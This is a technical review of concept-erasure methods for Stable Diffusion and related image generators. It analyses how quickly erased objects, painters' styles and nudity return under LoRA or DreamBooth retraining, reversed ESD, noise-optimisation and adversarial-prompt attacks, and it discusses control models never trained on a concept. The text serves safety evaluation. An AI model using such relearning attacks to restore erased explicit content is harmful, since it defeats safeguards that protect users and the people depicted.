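Liu and Zhang's test has two weaknesses as a measure of relearning speed. They set no recovery threshold, so the 245 seconds are probably just the time that 500 updates take, at about half a second each. If so, the time would be the same whether the object came back fully or not at all. They also timed the cassette player, which the classifier recognised in only 6.75% of the original model's pictures. If each figure rests on 400 pictures, the original model drew 27 recognisable cassette players, the ESD model after DreamBooth drew 20, and the UCE model after DreamBooth drew 36. Differences that small can easily arise by chance. The French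 horn, which the classifier recognised in 99.75% of the original model's pictures, would have made a far better test.

### Bringing an object back without pictures

The study's second probe needs no reference images. It reverses ESD by training the U-Net's attention layers for about 200 updates. The training target is the prediction for a broader term (for a church, "a photo of a building") plus a multiple of the difference between the predictions for the object's name and for an empty prompt. Average accuracy rose to 76.68% in the ESD models, slightly above the original model's, and to 48.80% in the UCE models. Liu and Zhang give the UCE average as 59.03% in their text, but the ten results in their table average 48.80%.

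Reversed ESD took 369 seconds on the cassette player, longer than DreamBooth, even though it uses fewer than half as many updates.

The probe uses no pictures, so whatever comes back must come from a model, but it is unclear which one. If it comes from the erased model, the probe could be better evidence of retained knowledge than DreamBooth. Liu and Zhang describe the probe as using signals inside the erased model. But ESD had trained that model to steer away from the object when prompted with its name, so adding a positive multiple of that steering should deepen the erasure. If the original model supplied the predictions instead, as it does in ordinary ESD, then the probe copied the object from the original, and its success is not evidence of what the erased model kept. The ESD results fit this explanation, since nine of the ten objects ended within 4 points of the original model's accuracy.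 The UCE results fit it less well, because the original's predictions would have been just as available, yet the tench reached only 4.5%.

### Five painters, and scores that are too high

For styles, Liu and Zhang measured the CLIP similarity between each picture and a phrase such as "a Van Gogh-style painting". They scored the original model separately for each erasure method.

| Painter | Original (ESD test) | After ESD | Then DreamBooth | Original (UCE test) | After UCE | Then DreamBooth |
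|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso | 0.296 | 0.170 | 0.470 | 0.249 | 0.153 | 0.618 |
| Van Gogh | 0.189 | 0.055 | 0.492 | 0.189 | 0.109 | 0.293 |
| Rembrandt | 0.186 | 0.044 | 0.870 | 0.186 | 0.126 | 0.248 |
| Warhol | 0.196 | 0.096 | 0.526 | 0.198 | 0.025 | 0.252 |
| Caravaggio | 0.226 | 0.099 | 0.971 | 0.233 | 0.085 | 0.884 |

After DreamBooth, every painter's style scored higher than it had in the original model. The average was 0.666 for the ESD models and 0.459 for the UCE models, against roughly 0.21 to 0.22 before erasure. Liu and Zhang conclude that fine-tuning restored the styles and even improved on the original. But the high scores may reflect copying, since images that reproduced the reference paintings would also look more like Caravaggio's work than the original model's imitations did.

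Yet copying alone should not produce a score of 0.971 if the score compares a picture with a phrase. In the CeFlune experiments, which give a sense of the normal range, the original model's pictures of five other artists averaged 0.315 against their prompts, and pictures from a badly damaged model still averaged about 0.14 against ordinary captions. A genuine Caravaggio would presumably score near 0.315. Comparing two nearly identical images should give a value close to 1, so some of these scores may measure similarity to the reference paintings. The score of 0.025 for Warhol after UCE is well below the damaged model's average. The two studies may have used different versions of CLIP, but that seems unlikely to explain gaps this large.

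The scores also have smaller inconsistencies. The original model's score for Picasso is 0.296 in one test and 0.249 in the other. For the UCE test, Liu and Zhang give averages of 0.245 before erasure and 0.115 after it, but the five rows average 0.211 and 0.100. None of this casts doubt on the direction of the change, but the style scores are too inconsistent to be read as percentages of recovery or as evidence that styles return more completely than objects.

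Reversed ESD gave more ordinary values, averaging 0.217 in the ESD models and 0.259 in the UCE models. These are close to the original model's values, which would be expected if the erased models had kept the styles, but also if the probe had copied them from the original. The DreamBooth runs also cannot show how quickly a model never trained on Caravaggio's paintings would learn his style, because they did not include such a model.

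### Van Gogh in six erased models

The Van Gogh test in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* uses models from ESD, UCE, AdvUnlearn, SPM, ConceptPrune and CeFlune. SPM blocks the concept with small adapters added to the network, and ConceptPrune sets the weights that respond most to the concept to zero. CeFlune retrains only the layers whose pattern of activity changes most when the prompt names the concept.

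Li, Liu and colleagues retrained every model with rank-4 LoRA matrices on the U-Net's attention layers and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. The original Stable Diffusion model generated the training images, so they show its version of Van Gogh's style. Such images may be easier for a model derived from Stable Diffusion to learn than photographs of his actual paintings.

The paper measures an erasure rate, the percentage of pictures in which a detector does not find the style. The detector is a classifier that ranks artists, and it counts a picture as a Van Gogh if he is anywhere in its top ten. This is lenient, since a picture counts even if nine other painters rank above him. The test prompts also favoured detection, because a prompt qualified only if the original model had drawn a detectable Van Gogh from it five times out of five. The original model's erasure rate is therefore 0%. A retrained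 model that also reaches 0% matches it on this measure, though a stricter detector might still tell the two apart.

As the relearning curves showed, Van Gogh's style came back fully in CeFlune's model but only partly in AdvUnlearn's. The six models had started from very different places, however:

| Erased model | Erasure rate before relearning | Erasure rate after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| CeFlune | 99% | 0% |
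| AdvUnlearn | 92% | 72.5% |
| ESD | 90% | between 1.5% and 18.5% |
| ConceptPrune | 74.5% | between 1.5% and 18.5% |
| SPM | 53.5% | between 1.5% and 18.5% |
| UCE | 43.5% | between 1.5% and 18.5% |

Before retraining, UCE's model still produced a detectable Van Gogh style in more than half its pictures. It could therefore gain at most 42 points before reaching the final range, whereas CeFlune's gained 99. A low final erasure rate is thus less informative for UCE and SPM, which had left much of the style visible. CeFlune's result is the most striking because its erasure was the most thorough by the usual measure, yet the model lost all of it within 100 updates.

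### Where the erasure was, and what the retraining can reach

Unlike the other five methods, AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder and leaves the U-Net unchanged. The LoRA in this test trains only the U-Net. The mathematics of LoRA makes it plausible that this mismatch explains the slow return, but the paper does not test it.

Take UCE first, which edits the key and value matrices in the U-Net's cross-attention layers. If it erases a single embedding $c$ by sending it to $c^*$, its formula simplifies to

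$$W = W^{\text{old}} + W^{\text{old}}(c^* - c)\,c^{\top}M^{-1},$$

where $M$ is the matrix that the formula inverts. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. A LoRA of rank 4 on the same matrix can cancel it exactly, for every possible prompt. Erasing a few embeddings together raises the rank, but never above the number of embeddings.

After AdvUnlearn, the U-Net is intact but receives the wrong input. Where the original encoder would have sent $c$ for Van Gogh's name, the retrained one sends some other vector $\tilde c$. The LoRA has to make the U-Net treat the new vector as it used to treat the old one, so for the keys it needs

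$$(W_k + BA)\,\tilde c = W_k c,$$

and the values need the same. For one vector this is again a rank-one problem. But a text encoder mixes each word with its neighbours, so Van Gogh's name produces a different vector, with a different error, in every prompt. A correction of rank 4 can cancel all these errors exactly only if, once they have passed through $W_k$, they span no more than four dimensions. Otherwise training must find a compromise, or teach the U-Net to paint like Van Gogh whatever the prompt. Either could take longer than 100 updates.

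If this account is right, AdvUnlearn's resistance is not evidence that the style is gone. AdvUnlearn leaves the U-Net unchanged, so putting back the original text encoder restores the original model without training. IVO, an attack from the same paper, offers some support. It keeps the prompt and weights fixed and adjusts only the noise from which the picture starts. Across six concepts, including Van Gogh's style, it brought the concept back in 57.5% of attempts on AdvUnlearn's models and 94.17% on ESD's. However, the starting noise comes from running the original model backwards on a picture of the concept, so some of what reappears may come from that picture.

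The size of the edit does not explain the ranking. To erase parachutes, ESD changed 816 million weights (about 76% of the model), AdvUnlearn changed 7 million, and CeFlune changed 11 million. AdvUnlearn and CeFlune each altered six of the model's linear layers, yet they ranked at opposite ends of the Van Gogh test.

ConceptPrune removes weights from the U-Net's feed-forward layers, which the LoRA did not train, yet Van Gogh's style still returned to at least 81.5% of its pictures. Retraining therefore does not always have to reach the edited layers, since training the attention layers was evidently enough to make up for damage elsewhere in the U-Net. The earlier explanation for ESD-x's advantage over ESD-u, that fine-tuning easily reverses an edit to the weights it updates, may therefore be incomplete. AdvUnlearn's result could depend mainly on its edit being upstream of everything the LoRA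 can change.

AdvUnlearn is also the only one of the six methods that trains against prompts designed to bring the concept back, and this might slow relearning regardless of where the edit is made. But CeFlune's models were about as resistant to such prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that searches for them, succeeded in 25.65% of attempts on AdvUnlearn's models and 26.59% on CeFlune's, averaged over the six concepts. That resistance did not protect CeFlune's Van Gogh erasure from 100 LoRA updates, which counts against this explanation.

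A direct test would be to add LoRA matrices to AdvUnlearn's text encoder as well as its U-Net. If the style then returned as fast as in the other models, the location of the edit would probably explain the delay. A second check would be to teach the style under a rare token, provided that the retrained encoder still encodes that token roughly as it did before. Slow relearning in both tests would suggest that the adversarial training caused the delay instead.

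## How fast does erased nudity return?

Erased models begin to generate nudity again within about 50 retraining updates, but after 300 they still generate it far less often than the original model. The most detailed figures come from *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, October 2024), which proposes a defence against relearning. Its baselines, which lack that defence, are six erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that the researchers retrained.

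### Six models over 300 updates

Gao and colleagues retrained each model on HRM-m, a set of nude pictures that another generator had made from several prompts instead of one. They measured the nudity score before retraining and after 50, 100, 200 and 300 updates. The test prompts came from I2P, a public collection of risky prompts, and differed from the captions in HRM-m. The scores therefore show how far nudity had returned in general, beyond the captions used in retraining. (Nudity can also return after fine-tuning on harmless pictures, a separate phenomenon that *SPQR* (2025) benchmarks.)

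Three of the models come from ESD. Two use ESD-u, with the erasure strength $\eta$ set to 1 in one and 3 in the other. The third, ESD-f-3, changes every weight in the U-Net and also uses $\eta = 3$. The original model's nudity score was 97.18%.

| Erased model | Before retraining | 50 updates | 100 updates | 200 updates | 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u-1 | 6.34 | 19.01 | 21.83 | 30.28 | 34.51 |
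| ESD-u-3 | 3.52 | 26.76 | 38.73 | 36.62 | 33.80 |
| ESD-f-3 | 6.34 | 32.39 | 56.34 | 60.56 | 55.63 |
| SDD | 1.41 | 33.10 | 57.04 | 52.11 | 54.23 |
| UCE | 16.90 | 36.62 | 44.37 | 47.89 | 36.62 |
| RECE | 4.93 | 16.20 | 19.72 | 22.54 | 22.54 |

Most of the recovery came in the first 100 updates. The average of the six scores rose from 6.6% to 27.3% after 50 updates and 39.7% after 100, then hardly changed, reaching 41.7% after 200 and 39.6% after 300. Gao and colleagues attribute the quick return partly to harmless concepts that survive the erasure, such as skin. The highest score in the table, 60.56% for ESD-f-3, is less than two-thirds of the original model's.

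With a 10% margin, the recovery threshold is 87.5%. No model reached it at any of the four checks, so every relearning time is "more than 300 steps". A lower threshold of 48.59%, half the original model's score, separates the models. SDD and ESD-f-3 passed it between steps 50 and 100. UCE peaked at 47.89%, one image short, and the other three stayed at least 9 points below the threshold. This experiment also lacks a model that was never trained on nudity, so the anamnesis index can't be calculated.

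One way to compare the models without a threshold is the relearning convergence delay, which *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* introduces. At each update, it takes the difference between the model's error on the forgotten data and the error of a model fully trained on that data, and it adds up these differences. A version for nudity scores, divided by the number of updates $K$, is the average shortfall from the original model:

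$$\bar D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[S(\theta_{\text{orig}}) - S(\theta_k)\right].$$

Linear interpolation between the measured scores gives a shortfall of about 48 points for ESD-f-3, 51 for SDD, 57 for UCE, 65 for ESD-u-3, 72 for ESD-u-1 and 78 for RECE. A model that never drew any nudity would have a shortfall of 97. UCE's figure is low partly because UCE had removed less nudity to begin with.

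### A low starting score does not predict a slow return

SDD's model had the lowest score before retraining, 1.41%, but the highest by update 100, 57.04%. RECE's model started at 4.93% and reached only 19.72% by update 100. Across the six models, the correlation between the starting score and the score at update 100 is −0.01. Six models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but they do show that a test before retraining can be badly misleading, since SDD would look like the most thorough method on that test alone.

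Stronger erasure did not slow the return of nudity in the ESD-u models. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 3 lowered the starting score from 6.34% to 3.52%, but after 100 updates the $\eta = 3$ model produced nudity in 38.73% of its pictures, compared with 21.83% for the $\eta = 1$ model. By update 300 the two were level.

RECE, which extends UCE's edit, provides better evidence that extra erasure helps. Its model started 12 points below UCE's and stayed 14 to 25 points below it throughout retraining. Both methods edit the same key and value matrices, so the advantage probably comes from the additional embeddings that RECE covers.

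General damage does not explain the order here, although it could also make a model slow to relearn. Before retraining, Gao and colleagues measured each model's picture quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated pictures with real photographs and is lower when they are more alike. RECE's model, the slowest to relearn, had an FID of 17.47, close to the original model's 16.71. The two fastest, ESD-f-3 and SDD, had the worst values, 21.38 and 21.12. But this check uses COCO captions, so it could miss damage to a model's ability to draw bodies.

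### How much of this is chance?

Every score in the table is a multiple of 1/142. SDD's 1.41% is 2 pictures out of 142, and the original model's 97.18% is 138. *Empty SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) uses a nudity benchmark of 142 prompts, so Gao and colleagues presumably scored one picture per prompt on a set of the same size. If so, a single picture changes a score by 0.7 percentage points.

If a model draws nudity with probability $p$, the standard error of a score based on $n$ pictures is

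$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p = 0.5$ and $n = 142$, the standard error is 4.2 points, so a model that draws nudity half the time would score between about 42% and 58% in 95% of tests. The difference between two such models has a standard error of 5.9 points because both scores vary, and a gap of less than about 12 points could easily be chance. ESD-f-3 and SDD are never more than 9 points apart, so they cannot be ranked from the table. The 37-point gap between SDD and RECE at update 100 is far too large to be chance.

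The starting scores are also uncertain. SDD's two nude pictures out of 142 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 5%. Its lead over ESD-u-3 (5 pictures) and RECE (7 pictures) before retraining may therefore be due to chance, though its lead over UCE (24 pictures) is not. This weakens the claim that SDD erased the most, but SDD still relearned much faster than RECE from a similarly low start.

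These calculations assume that each score comes from an independent sample. Gao and colleagues used the same prompts throughout, which should make comparisons between models somewhat more precise, because a prompt that rarely produces nudity in one model rarely does in the others. But the formula covers only the sampling error in the scores. Retraining the same model with a different random seed could also change its curve, and the table gives only one score per check. Scoring 2,500 pictures would reduce the standard error near 50% to 1 point, but it would not show how much the training runs vary.

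Four of the six curves fall at some point. The largest fall is UCE's, from 47.89% to 36.62% between updates 200 and 300, a loss of 16 pictures. Chance would produce a change that large between two scores about one time in twenty, and the table contains 18 changes between successive checks during retraining, so one such change is not surprising. The other falls are well within the noise.

Longer training may also have made the pictures worse. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) retrained an ESD model on Van Gogh's style and saw the style return by update 100. After that, the pictures matched their prompts less well and looked more like the training images. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025), which measures the recovery of nudity and other erased concepts, reports that the LoRA matrices used for recovery also raised the model's FID. If the same happened in Gao and colleagues' experiment,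 the nudity score could have fallen because the model had started to copy its training images or draw malformed bodies, not because it was forgetting nudity again.

### Other detectors give a different answer

Gao and colleagues also measured the ESD-f-3 model with two other scores. The unsafe score is the percentage of pictures that Stable Diffusion's safety checker flags. The NSFW ("not safe for work") score is an average harmfulness rating from a detector based on CLIP.

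| Measure | Original model | Before retraining | 50 updates | 100 updates | 200 updates | 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity score | 97.18 | 6.34 | 32.39 | 56.34 | 60.56 | 55.63 |
| Unsafe score | 71.13 | 8.45 | 39.44 | 48.59 | 54.23 | 57.75 |
| NSFW score | 42.29 | 11.30 | 36.42 | 44.28 | 46.48 | 49.86 |

After 300 steps, the retrained model had regained 57% of the original's nudity score and 81% of its unsafe score, while its NSFW score was 18% above the original's. With a 10% margin, the relearning time is between 50 and 100 steps by the NSFW score but more than 300 by the other two. Whether nudity appears to have fully returned therefore depends on the score used. The nudity score is the better guide to nudity because, as Gao and colleagues point out, the other two measure unsafe content in general. The NSFW score is also an average of ratings, so it can rise when some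 pictures become more explicit, even if no more of them contain nudity.

*VisualErase* (2026) reports that NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, often flags pictures that are censored or not explicit, and instead uses a model that interprets the whole picture. If Gao and colleagues' detector has the same fault, its error may vary along the curve. Before retraining, it flagged only 1.41% of the pictures from SDD's model, so it raised few false alarms at that stage. But retraining may have brought back nude bodies and also clothed or half-covered ones, which a detector is more likely to misjudge. Part of the early rise could therefore be false alarms. Checking a sample of the flagged pictures from each stage could settle this.

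### Later tests and newer models

Erased nudity also returns quickly in later work on Stable Diffusion 1.x, but the results are hard to compare with these curves. Abdalla and colleagues report that an ESD model soon generated explicit content again. They show sample pictures instead of scores, and the earliest are from update 500, well after Gao and colleagues' last check.

*Patronus* (2025) reports a much faster return in two erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. One was erased with ESD-x, a variant Gao and colleagues did not test, and the other with SafeGen, which corrupts the model's rendering of pornographic images. Both erasures failed completely in fewer than 20 training iterations. However, *Patronus* tracks this failure with the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt and does not measure nudity directly. The ESD-x model's score reached 32.5 after one iteration,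 while an entirely black picture would score about 16. A picture can match much of a prompt, including its setting and the people in it, without containing any nudity, so the jump may show that the model had started to follow prompts again before it drew many nudes. This could explain why the ESD models in Gao and colleagues' test still had nudity scores of only 19% to 32% after 50 updates.

There is less evidence on larger and newer generators. Gao and colleagues also retrained erased versions of SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.4, and found that these models produced harmful images again after 100 updates. The paper shows the images but gives no nudity scores.

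The SDXL models may behave differently because some methods erase less from them. Novello and Tonello observe that methods that compute new weights directly, such as UCE, are much less effective on SDXL, particularly for nudity and artistic styles. They suspect the cause is SDXL's larger key and value matrices, which hold 340 million weights, compared with 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5. An SDXL model erased with UCE might therefore start a relearning test with a much higher nudity score than the 16.90% in the table, and a high score after 50 updates would then be weak evidence that nudity had returned quickly.

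*Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that retraining raised the average nudity rate of six erased versions of FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model, from 7.60% to 50.47%. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the rate rose from 8.60% to 40.29%. The retraining also draws on the original model, so some of the returning nudity may come from there, and the figures are not comparable with those for relearning from images alone. *TEA* (2026) tests the erasure of explicit content on Stable Diffusion 3.5 against hostile prompts but leaves relearning for future work.

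## How fast does a model learn a concept it never saw?

A generator that has never seen a painting can learn to imitate a particular painter from about twenty pictures, in at most 1,000 weight updates. So if an erased model paints like Van Gogh again after training on twenty of his pictures, that alone is not evidence that it had kept his style. It would be evidence only if the erased model relearned the style faster than a model that had never seen a painting.

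The tests on erased versions of Stable Diffusion did not include a model that had never seen the erased concept. Researchers have built close approximations of such a model for other purposes, and these put rough limits on how long a model takes to learn a new concept.

### A generator trained only on photographs

The best of these models is Blank Canvas Diffusion, which Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) built in *Opt-In Art* to test whether a model must see art before it can imitate an artist. They started from SA-1B, a public collection of photographs, and removed those that happened to include art, such as a tapestry on a wall. One filter dropped images whose captions contained words like "painting", "sketch" or "cubism". A second dropped images that CLIP matched too closely to such words. This left 9.11 million captioned photographs. Ren and colleagues estimate that a third of Stable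 Diffusion 1.4's training images, more than 191 million, contain artwork.

A generator can also get information about art from its text encoder. Stable Diffusion's encoder comes from CLIP, which was trained on images as well as captions, so its embedding of "Van Gogh" may carry information about what his paintings look like. Ren and colleagues instead used BERT, a language model trained only on text, though that text may have mentioned Van Gogh. They trained the autoencoder and the U-Net from scratch and otherwise followed the design of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Training took 11,432 hours of data-centre GPU time, compared with 150,000 for Stable Diffusion.

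They then taught this model 17 artists, including Van Gogh, Picasso, Hokusai and Warhol, with a separate LoRA for each, which they call an art adapter. Each adapter learned from 9 to 50 paintings, 21.88 on average, which Ren and colleagues picked for their consistent colour, brushwork and content. The captions described what each painting showed and ended with "in the style of sks art", where "sks" is the rare token from early versions of DreamBooth. In the report's notation, the loss is

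$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta,\theta'}(z_t, c_{\text{style}}, t) - \epsilon\rVert_2^2 + w\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta,\theta'}(z_t, c_{\text{plain}}, t) - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, c_{\text{plain}}, t)\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $\theta'$ stands for the adapter's weights, $c_{\text{style}}$ for the caption with the ending, and $c_{\text{plain}}$ for the same caption without it. The left term, the style loss, is the ordinary diffusion loss on the paintings. The right term, the content loss, penalises differences between the adapted model's prediction and the original model's when the caption doesn't mention the style. This ties the style to the token, so ordinary prompts still produce photographs. Ren and colleagues set the weight $w$ to 50.

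Each adapter was trained for 1,000 updates with five pictures per update and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$. That makes 5,000 pictures, counting repeats, so an adapter with 22 paintings was trained on each one about 230 times.

### What 1,000 updates achieved

Ren and colleagues measured style with the Contrastive Style Descriptor, a network that represents a picture's style as a vector. The score is the average similarity between a generated picture and the artist's paintings. They compared the adapter with putting the artist's name in Stable Diffusion's prompt, and with two methods, StyleAligned and StyleID, that copy the style of a single reference painting without changing any weights. The last column comes from a separate comparison on Derain, Miró, Klimt, Picasso and Lichtenstein.

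| Model | Method | Style score, 17 artists | Style score, 5 artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank Canvas Diffusion | Adapter | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Blank Canvas Diffusion | StyleAligned | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Blank Canvas Diffusion | StyleID | not given | 0.11 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Artist's name | 0.22 | not given |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Adapter | not given | 0.21 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | StyleAligned | 0.47 | 0.43 |
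| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | StyleID | not given | 0.29 |

With the adapter, the model that had never trained on paintings scored 0.34 on style, well above the 0.22 that Stable Diffusion scored when prompted with the artist's name. It followed the rest of the prompt slightly less well, with a CLIP score of 0.21 against 0.26. Ren and colleagues also showed 42 people three works by an artist and asked which of two generated pictures matched them better. Across 2,242 responses, people chose the adapter's picture over the name-prompted one 76.2% of the time.

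This comparison favours the adapter. It trained on a hand-picked, consistent set of paintings, and the style score apparently compares its pictures with the same set. Stable Diffusion gets only the artist's name, which doesn't specify the part of a long career used for scoring. Some of the adapter's lead may therefore come from how closely its pictures resemble its training set.

A fairer comparison gives both models the same paintings. When the task was to restyle an existing picture, judges rated the adapter on Blank Canvas Diffusion about as highly as an adapter on Stable Diffusion. In the five-artist comparison, the adapter scored higher on Blank Canvas Diffusion (0.35) than on Stable Diffusion (0.21). The adapter's settings may suit Stable Diffusion less well, since Ren and colleagues tested several of them on their own model. That seems more likely than that having seen art made a model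 worse at learning a style.

Stable Diffusion's extensive earlier training on art gave it no visible advantage after 1,000 updates on about twenty paintings. Someone comparing only the final pictures could not have identified which of the two models had been trained on art before. An erased model that passes a relearning test judged only on final pictures has therefore done no more than a model never trained on the concept can do.

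### Where earlier exposure to art still helps

StyleAligned gives the opposite result. It scored 0.47 on Stable Diffusion, the highest value in the table, but only 0.22 on Blank Canvas Diffusion. Judges also preferred StyleAligned on Stable Diffusion to the Blank Canvas adapter, whose pictures they chose only 31.5% of the time. StyleID showed a similar gap between the two models. Both methods leave the weights unchanged and can only use what the model has already learned, which is presumably why they work much better on a model trained on millions of paintings.

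Ren and colleagues also tried textual inversion, which searches for an embedding that makes the model draw a given set of pictures, again without changing the weights. With Van Gogh's paintings as the target, the search succeeded on Stable Diffusion. It failed on Blank Canvas Diffusion, although that model could learn his style with a small change to its weights.

Part of the gap may come from general model quality rather than exposure to art. Stable Diffusion trained on about 600 million images and Blank Canvas Diffusion on 9 million. On COCO captions, Stable Diffusion's FID was 12.54 and Blank Canvas Diffusion's was 23.60 (lower is better). A weaker model may learn less from any reference painting.

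If earlier exposure does help, a retraining test should detect it mainly in the first updates, before a model that never saw the concept catches up. Ren and colleagues had no reason to publish scores from those updates and did not, so if the recovery threshold is Stable Diffusion's own score of 0.22, we know only that Blank Canvas Diffusion crossed it within the first 1,000 updates.

That limit is too loose to help interpret the fastest result for an erased style. After CeFlune erased Van Gogh's style, a detector found it in 93.5% of the model's pictures after 50 updates with one picture each. Blank Canvas Diffusion used a hundred times as many pictures and twice the learning rate. The difference hints that the CeFlune model had kept something, but Blank Canvas Diffusion might also have produced a detectable Van Gogh by update 50. The tests used different measures of style, and CeFlune's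 detector was lenient. Two upper limits, 50 updates for one model and 1,000 for the other, are not enough to calculate an anamnesis index (the erased model's relearning time divided by the control's).

### Small changes to the training recipe

The same model, never trained on a style, can appear to learn it quickly or slowly depending on the training recipe. In the restyling test, the adapter's style score was 0.14 without the content loss and 0.29 with $w$ at 20 or 50, although the paintings were the same. A researcher who used the style loss alone on the control and both losses on the erased model would therefore find a large difference unrelated to erasure.

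The rank of the LoRA also had an effect, which Ren and colleagues regard as minor. Rank 1 gave a style score of 0.29 and rank 64 gave 0.21, although the rank-64 adapter preserved the picture's content better. The rank-1 result is the important one for relearning tests, because a rank-1 matrix is the smallest correction LoRA can make to a layer, and it was enough to teach a style to a model trained without art. An erased model that recovers a style through an equally small correction may therefore have kept none of it.

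Ren and colleagues suggest that a model can learn much of what it needs to imitate an art style from ordinary photographs. They used a method that estimates which training images most influenced a generated picture. For a picture in Picasso's style, the top five were all paintings from the adapter's training set, but for pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top matches were photographs. They acknowledge that the method is approximate, but photographs do contain vivid colours, flat shapes and strong outlines, and a model that can already draw these has less to learn.

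### How pure is the control?

If the control's training data contained undetected examples of the concept, the control will learn it too fast. Its shorter learning time pushes the anamnesis index up towards 1 and makes the erasure look more thorough than it was.

One of Opt-In Art's researchers checked 10,000 images from the filtered collection by hand and found artwork in 71 of them, down from 315 before filtering. If that rate holds for the whole collection, about 65,000 of its 9.11 million images still contain some art. Even a small leak could matter, because twenty paintings are enough to teach a style, but none of the 71 images contained a painting. They included 38 sculptures, 12 logos, 12 installations and three drawings. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 in 10,000 images contain a painting, which means fewer than about 2,700 in the whole collection. Few of those are likely to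 be by any one of the 17 artists. The failure of textual inversion also suggests that the model had learned little or nothing of Van Gogh.

For a test of an erased painter, the larger problem is that Blank Canvas Diffusion has learned too little about painting. Erasing Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion leaves Monet, Gauguin and thousands of other painters in place, so the erased model retains what it learned about canvas and thick paint. The right control is a model trained on everything except Van Gogh. It would probably learn his style faster than Blank Canvas Diffusion, which must also learn what paint looks like. Using Blank Canvas Diffusion instead would therefore make the index too low and overstate how much of Van Gogh the erased model had kept.

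### A character newer than the model

A concept that did not exist when a model was trained cannot have been in its training data, so it can serve as a control without any filtering. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* to test whether perfect filtering of training data would permanently keep a concept out of a model. They chose Sprigatito, a Pokémon character released in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4.

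Creţu and colleagues tested a model on Sprigatito, a concept it had never seen. They prompted it with the name and 20 written descriptions, five times each, but it never drew Sprigatito. After they trained a LoRA on 200 pictures from a web search, the model could draw Sprigatito and even put glasses on it. When they trained both the U-Net and the text encoder, 87 of 100 pictures showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

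The name might have helped, since "gatito" is Spanish for a small cat, so the test was repeated with the letters shuffled into "Gtriiaostp". Training the U-Net alone still taught the model the character, but the model could not reliably add the glasses. Training the text encoder as well brought the result to 85 of 100, about the same as with the original name, so a meaningful name was helpful but not necessary.

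This test measured success only at the end of training, so it shows that 200 pictures are enough but not how fast the model learns. To measure speed, a researcher could erase an older Pokémon character from the model, retrain the model on it, and compare the number of training steps with the number needed for a new character that the model has never seen. One pair would prove little, because some characters are easier to draw than others. With twenty old and twenty new characters, the differences in difficulty should roughly average out. The experiment would not require training a generator from scratch.

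### Filtered models for nudity and faces

Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an imperfect control for nudity. Its developers filtered explicit images out of the training data, but it still produced about half as many flagged pictures as version 1.4, and Creţu and colleagues cite later work that also got explicit images from the 2.x models. If version 2.0 learned nudity quickly from a few pictures, that might be because of explicit images the filter had missed.

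No published relearning curve appears to compare a filtered model with an erased one for nudity. The scores for six erased models, which averaged 39.7% after 100 updates, therefore have no baseline. A model never trained on nudity might have reached 5% by then, or 35%, since having seen skin, swimwear and classical sculpture would help it learn the concept.

The rest of Creţu and colleagues' paper concerns a sensitive category of images. They found that the best automated filter missed 6% of the images it was meant to remove, and that filtering gave no protection once users could fine-tune the weights. They also mention an older generator that could not draw people after its developers removed all pictures of people from the training data. Such a model would be a cleaner control than Stable Diffusion 2.0, but it would be unsuitable for testing nudity alone because it would have to learn the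 human body first.

An ordinary DreamBooth run can teach a model a stranger's face, which sets an upper limit on how long fresh learning takes. If a model can draw an erased celebrity again after the same kind of run, that does not by itself show that it retained anything about them. As with styles, the test needs to compare the number of steps the model takes to relearn the celebrity with the number it takes to learn a similar-looking person it has never seen.

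### Controls that take eight minutes to train

Small image classifiers are quick to retrain, so researchers can compare an unlearned network with a control trained without the deleted data. *Learning with Unlearning* (Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang, 2026) reports retraining times of about 485 seconds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 701 seconds on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The paper compares these controls with networks edited by its unlearning method. The relearning test was one pass through the deleted pictures, mixed with an equal number of others. The table gives accuracy on the deleted data in percent.

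| Deleted data | Control, before | Control, after | Edited network, before | Edited network, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class of ten (small network) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 91.73 |
| One class of ten (larger network) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 95.40 |
| One class of a hundred | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Airplanes, within a broader class | 28.67 | 95.10 | 69.23 | 94.63 |
| 500 random pictures | 91.28 | 94.36 | 96.92 | 97.18 |

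The first two rows show a successful test. Before relearning, the edited network and the control both recognised 0% of the deleted pictures. After one pass, the edited network recognised more than nine in ten and the control still recognised none, so the edit had clearly left much of the deleted information in the network.

In the third row, neither network relearned the class. This could mean that the edit worked, or that the test was too short, since a class in CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many pictures as one in CIFAR-10. The test seems to have been long enough to reveal retained knowledge, because with the method's repair step switched off, the edited network went from 9.67% to 93.00% in the same single pass.

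The airplane test fails for a different reason. The networks sorted ten kinds of object into five broad classes, and Vahedifar and colleagues deleted only the airplanes. The control had never seen an airplane, but it had already learned the broad class from its other members, and within one pass it learned that airplanes belong there. It ended level with the edited network, even though the edited network had forgotten less at the start. In another experiment, where networks chose between two classes at a time, one pass brought every model, including the control, to between 76% and 99%.

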